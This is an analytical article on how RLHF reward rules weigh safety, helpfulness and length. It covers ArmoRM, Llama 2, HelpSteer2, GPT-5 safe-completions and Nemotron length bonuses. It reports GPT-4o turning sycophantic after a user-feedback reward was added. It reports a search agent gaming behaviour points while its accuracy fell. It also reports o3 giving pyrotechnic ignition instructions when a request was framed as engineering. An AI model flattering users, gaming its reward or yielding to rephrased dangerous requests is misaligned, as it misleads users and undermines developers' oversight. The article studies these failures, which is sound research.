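The gates in ArmoRM and in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) are especially prone to setting the wrong weights because they take only the prompt as input. If someone asks for a short story and one of the sampled stories contains working instructions for a weapon, the gate will have set its weights for a story. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the gate gives safety too little weight on harmful prompts. ArmoRM's score of 92.2 on the safety part of RewardBench suggests that such errors aren't common on familiar test prompts, but it doesn't cover deliberately disguised prompts.

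A developer can reduce this risk by setting a minimum safety weight. With a minimum of 0.6, the warning outscores the recipe whatever the gate returns. On harmless prompts the minimum usually has little effect, because the responses have nearly equal safety scores that cancel when compared, unless the safety model is noisy or biased. Lowering the safety weight by mistake on a dangerous prompt can do serious harm. A gate seems more useful for verbosity, where the right sign changes between prompts and a mistake usually wastes only some of the reader's time.

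In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a classifier labels the task, and the label determines part of the instructions for writing the rubric. A wrong label could make the rubric omit the criteria that matter most. Policies may also learn to satisfy criteria with generic text. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to prevent this by pairing each prompt with a copy that changes one fact, such as a person's age from 40 to 60. Comparing the two identifies the criteria that depend on that fact, so that a response earns credit only for content specific to the prompt.

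Weights that depend on the prompt are also harder to audit. A safety team can look at three fixed weights and discuss whether 2 is too low, but ArmoRM's gate has about 6 million parameters. Nadaf points out that, because of the gate, no one direction in ArmoRM's features represents reward, and many of the library's tools require one. The library uses the average of the 19 directions by default, but this ignores the gate and may be misleading for any particular prompt.

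Wang and colleagues regard ArmoRM as easier to inspect than an ordinary reward model, and they have a good case when the alternative returns only one number. For any prompt, a developer can print the 19 weights and scores and see whether a response won because of helpfulness or something else. A safety team could run the gate on a few thousand dangerous prompts and read every case in which the safety weight was low. This would catch mistakes on those prompts, but unlike a fixed weight, it gives no guarantee about prompts the team didn't test.

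Fixed weights make only the last step of the calculation easy to audit, because the scores they multiply still come from large neural networks. Nadaf found that a common method for tracing a reward to parts of the network failed to predict which parts mattered, both in ArmoRM and in a Skywork model with a single score. Those tests used one pair of responses for each of three qualities, so they are only preliminary evidence that the inner workings of the two designs are similarly hard to understand.

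## What published systems do

About a year before ArmoRM, Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with a much cruder form of prompt-dependent weighting. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on these models, describes one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, each returning a score between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, each response received only one of the two scores:

R(x, y) = r_s(x, y) if the prompt is tagged as risky or r_s(x, y) < 0.15, and r_h(x, y) otherwise.

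The developers tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe response. They then applied the inverse sigmoid function to the chosen score and rescaled the result, to make training more stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty.

Of the three answers about household cleaners, the warning wins when only the threshold applies, even though no weighted sum ranks this compromise first. The recipe is scored on safety and gets 0.1, while the warning and the refusal are scored on helpfulness and get 0.5 and 0.2. If the developers had tagged the prompt, all three answers would be scored on safety, and the refusal would win with 1.0.

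The tags were needed because the threshold misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would be scored on helpfulness alone. The rule can also rank a flagged response above a safe one, because it scores the flagged response on safety and the safe one on helpfulness. For example, a flagged response with a safety score of 0.14 ranks above a harmless but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

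Meta reports that its latest chat model won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT, as judged by GPT-4. That result reflects the whole model, including its data and several rounds of training, so it isn't evidence that switching between reward scores works better than adding them.

### Constant weights in HelpSteer2

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA trained two reward models to predict people's ratings of a response, from 0 to 4, on each of five attributes. They combined the predictions using constant weights.

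| Use | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| Ranking responses, 340-billion-parameter model | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Training policies with the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The paper prints the 0.30 as "0, 3", evidently a misprint. The researchers searched for the ranking weights, apparently on RewardBench itself, and then used them to score the reward models on that benchmark, so the scores of 88.8 and 92.0 may be slightly too high. None of the five attributes is safety, so these weights don't balance safety against helpfulness.

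The negative weight on verbosity is less crude than a penalty per token, because the annotators rated verbosity relative to what the prompt called for. Two responses of the same length could get different ratings. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2.

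With the 70-billion-parameter model's ranking weights, "No" scores 7.6 and the sentence scores 6.7. Helpfulness accounts for 0.65 of the 0.9-point difference. The verbosity term adds 0.8, but the complexity term reduces the difference by 0.55 because the sentence also has a higher complexity rating. "No" would score higher on helpfulness alone, since the annotators had already marked the sentence down for saying more than the user wanted.

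Verbosity also has a small effective weight. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so they act almost as one attribute. If we multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the human ratings, helpfulness and correctness together contribute about 1.8 to the variation in the total, and verbosity contributes about 0.3.

Wang and colleagues dropped the complexity and verbosity terms when they trained policies. Responses still didn't get longer, averaging 1,514 characters before reinforcement learning and 1,497 after it. By contrast, Li and colleagues saw responses double in length when they trained Qwen3-8B without a length term.

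The HelpSteer2 ratings may explain part of this difference, because their correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06. If the helpfulness model has no length bias and the developer has no separate preference about length, the earlier formula implies that the right verbosity weight is zero. But training also lasted only 64 steps, and with more steps the model might have learned to use length to increase its reward.

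### Multiplying safety and helpfulness

In August 2025, OpenAI published the reward it used to train GPT-5 on safety-related prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define it as

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A response that fully follows OpenAI's content policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between. A severe violation therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is.

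A weighted sum with more weight on safety would also rank any response with s = 1 above any with s = 0. The sum and the product differ when every sampled response is severely unsafe. The sum then gives the highest reward to the most helpful response, which could be the clearest recipe for poisonous gas. The product gives every response zero reward, so training doesn't make the recipe clearer.

The product is also zero for a refusal with no helpfulness. If h measured only whether the response did what the user asked, a flat refusal would earn no more than the recipe. OpenAI avoids this by also counting indirect help. A refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative gets a positive h, so training favors it over both the recipe and the flat refusal.

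A response that partly violates the safety policy can still earn more reward than a fully safe one. With helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0.5, a response earns 0.5, which is more than a fully safe response with h = 0.4 earns. The researchers say they aim for strict adherence to the safety policy, but the formula enforces that only when the grader gives a safety score close to zero.

OpenAI's earlier method rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. That decision depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. The older o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic device when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly reworded request for the same information.

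The researchers compared the two methods by training two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Three to five people who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, controlled pair | 87% | 90% |
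| More helpful, controlled pair | 30% | 53% |
| Safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures leave out ties. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also cut the share of clearly unsafe ratings by a third.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when a reasoning model graded responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. On openly malicious prompts, safety was about the same overall, with a small decline for illicit requests. Safe responses to malicious prompts became more helpful, by an average of more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4.

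Part of that last gain comes from the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1 and a response that adds safety advice scores at least 2. In the human comparison, which didn't use this scale, raters still preferred safe-completions by a wide margin, so the improvement is probably real.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from multiplying h and s, because safe-completion training also changed the supervised examples that the model saw before reinforcement learning. The new examples trained it to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives. Training a third model on the same examples, but with a weighted sum of h and s as the reward, would isolate the effect of the product.

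### An extra reward in GPT-4o

Adding a reward can change the balance of a system even if the existing weights stay the same. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's fuller account, *expanding on sycophancy*, which Willison (2025) quotes under the date 2 May, reports that the update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

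A weighted sum could produce this effect. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 1.5 points higher on user feedback. With the main reward alone, the frank response ranks first. If the developer adds user feedback with a weight of 1, the flattering response scores half a point higher overall, although the main reward still has the same weight. If the algorithm rescales the total, as GRPO does, the main reward's share of the training signal also shrinks.

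However, OpenAI doesn't give a formula or any weights in this explanation, so the rewards may not have formed a simple sum. OpenAI also presented the explanation as an early assessment of several changes made at once. The episode is good evidence that developers should test a new reward together with the old ones, but much weaker evidence against constant weights, because a smaller constant weight on feedback might have prevented the problem.

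### Behaviour points in a search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a similar failure in more detail. Verma used the five-part reward discussed earlier, in which easy points replaced hard ones, to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. The main reward, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The other four parts, the behaviour terms, are a reward for grounding answers in the search results and three penalties.

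At step 500 of training, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of answers counted as grounded, and the model made roughly one search per question. It may have learned to search once and build an answer from the retrieved text because this earned the grounding points and avoided most penalties whether or not the answer was right.

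At step 1,302 training collapsed, with responses running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that the form of the reward was at fault and replaced the sum with

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behaviour terms),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose the behaviour terms add up to 0.4. Under the original sum, a completely wrong answer earns 0.4 and a correct one 1.4. Under the new rule they earn 0 and about 1.29.

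The new rule also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so a model that makes a dozen pointless searches and still fails is no longer penalised for them. Keeping those penalties would discourage the waste, but it could also teach the model to give up early on hard questions. Verma also warns that if the model almost never gets an answer partly right, F1 stays near zero and the behaviour terms have no effect.

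He argues that different weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, which is partly right. Small enough behaviour weights would rank correct answers above wrong ones. But only a conditional rule keeps the other reward terms from affecting which of two wrong answers scores higher, as with brevity in the mathematics experiments.

Verma's ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, only partly support the new rule. Training without the correctness condition gave worse results but didn't collapse, so the condition seems to improve the agent without being needed to prevent collapse. Training on F1 alone did collapse, and Verma stopped that run at about step 600. The tests of individual behaviour terms are incomplete, because one ran out of memory, one paused at about step 250 and one hadn't started. Verma also acknowledges that several sets of final results disagree. The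 account is therefore quite good evidence that reward rose while accuracy fell, but weaker evidence about which part of the repair mattered.

### Conciseness bonuses for good answers

NVIDIA's recent models apply a similar condition to length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using a language model as the reward model. Given two responses to the same prompt, it reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The policy generates 16 responses per prompt, and the reward model compares each response with the next, and the last with the first. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. A response's base reward is its average score across its two comparisons.

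When NVIDIA trained on this reward alone, responses grew quickly. Most of the growth was in the hidden reasoning, which the reward model never saw. NVIDIA therefore added two length terms, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, each with a constant weight of 0.5. Each term multiplies this weight by a brevity score,

1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min),

minus the group's average brevity score. Here ℓ is the response's length, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The longest answer therefore always gets 0.5 points less than the shortest, whether the lengths run from 100 to 110 tokens or from 100 to 10,000.

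The shortest response also earns a bonus of 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, which means the top four in a group of 16 without ties. The reasoning and the answer have separate bonuses, so a response that qualifies and is shortest on both gains 2 points over one that is longest on both. This is a large difference when the helpfulness scores span only 4 points.

The condition handles the odd-numbers question better than the length terms alone. If the user writes "just the number", the bare number is probably among the best responses. As the shortest answer, it then gains 1 point over the longest, with 0.5 from the length term and 0.5 from the bonus. If the user writes "show me why", the bare number should score too low to qualify for the bonus, and its advantage falls to 0.5. The explanation still has to be better by enough to make up that 0.5, because the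 length term always favours the shorter answer.

Even if all 16 responses are poor, the shortest can earn the bonus by being among the least poor.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. NVIDIA introduced the length terms and the bonuses together, so it's unclear from this result whether the bonuses were necessary. This reward has no separate safety term. The balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the preference data used to train the reward model, rather than on a weight that a developer can read.

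*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same length terms and bonuses to slow the growth in token count without lowering quality. It compares every pair of responses instead of comparing them in a circle.

### Other ways to charge for length

A developer can penalise long responses that do badly instead of rewarding short ones that do well. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a run that penalised length only in responses whose reward was at or below the group's average. The penalty starts at 32,768 tokens and grows over the next 16,384 tokens to a maximum of 0.25, so a penalised response of 40,960 tokens would lose 0.125. In a group with both successes and failures, a successful response is not penalised for its length.

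The paper describes this as a penalty on long failed responses, but as stated the rule also applies when every response succeeds, because all the rewards then equal the average. That seems reasonable, since only brevity is left to improve. When every response fails equally, the rule favours stopping sooner, but only beyond a very generous length. Late in the run, the developers added a small term for relative length, so the reward changed during training.

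None of the five runs in that paper used a KL penalty, so the earlier argument that this penalty makes outcomes change smoothly with the weights doesn't apply to them.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, lowers the score of an over-length response only when the original score is positive. But the score comes from a Skywork reward model trained on comparisons, so zero is an arbitrary cutoff for deciding which over-length responses to penalize.

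*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) abandons constant length weights. The reasoning and answers grew longer during training, so the developers strengthened the penalties on relative length and stopped excluding cut-off responses from training on other tasks, which controlled the length. They then found that alternately tightening and loosening the controls improved accuracy while keeping verbosity lower. This resembles a Lagrange multiplier adjusted by hand. A run with the penalties held at their average strength would test whether the cycle itself helped.

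The table lists the rules for which the developers give a reason.

| System | Date | How it combines the scores | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | July 2023 | Safety score for tagged prompts or safety below 0.15, otherwise helpfulness score | Give safety priority on risky prompts |
| HelpSteer2 policies, Wang and colleagues | June 2024 | Constant weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence | Best separation of good and bad responses on RewardBench |
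| GPT-5 safety training, Yuan and colleagues | August 2025 | Helpfulness multiplied by safety | Reward only responses that are both helpful and safe |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | December 2025 | Base reward plus constant length terms, with a bonus for short responses among the best | Reduce needless reasoning without encouraging short, poor answers |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | March 2026 | Same as *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Slow the growth in tokens without losing quality |
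| Search agent, Verma | July 2026 | Correctness, plus behaviour terms that count only as the answer becomes correct | Stop wrong answers from earning behaviour points |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* | November 2026 | Length penalties that tighten and loosen during training | Improve accuracy while keeping verbosity lower |

### Reading the rules as evidence

The developers in the table often add conditions to a weighted sum or replace it with a product. The table isn't enough to tell how common this is overall, because most closed laboratories don't publish their reward rules, and four of the seven rows come from NVIDIA, whose teams reuse one another's methods. A rule used in a released model also didn't necessarily beat the alternatives. A team may keep the first version that works, and a simpler sum might have worked too.

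Few of these accounts include the ablations that would settle the question. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA would need four runs: one without length control, one with only the length terms, one with only the bonuses and one with both. It would also need to try several weights on the length terms, because the bonuses might only make up for a poorly chosen weight.

*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, compares different constant weights. Its reward adds scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a base reward. Of the weights tested, equal weights on the three added scores gave the best safety results on two benchmarks, WildJailbreak and StrongReject. Both benchmarks measure safety, so a different ratio might still have produced more useful answers. The paper doesn't compare a sum with a product or a conditional rule.

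Even a complete list of reward weights would not fully describe how training balances the rewards, because developers also train in stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first on many tasks with checkable answers, then on software engineering, and finally on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes returning to checkable tasks after the preference stage. How much each kind of reward shapes the finished model therefore depends partly on the order and length of the stages, which are not in any single reward's formula.
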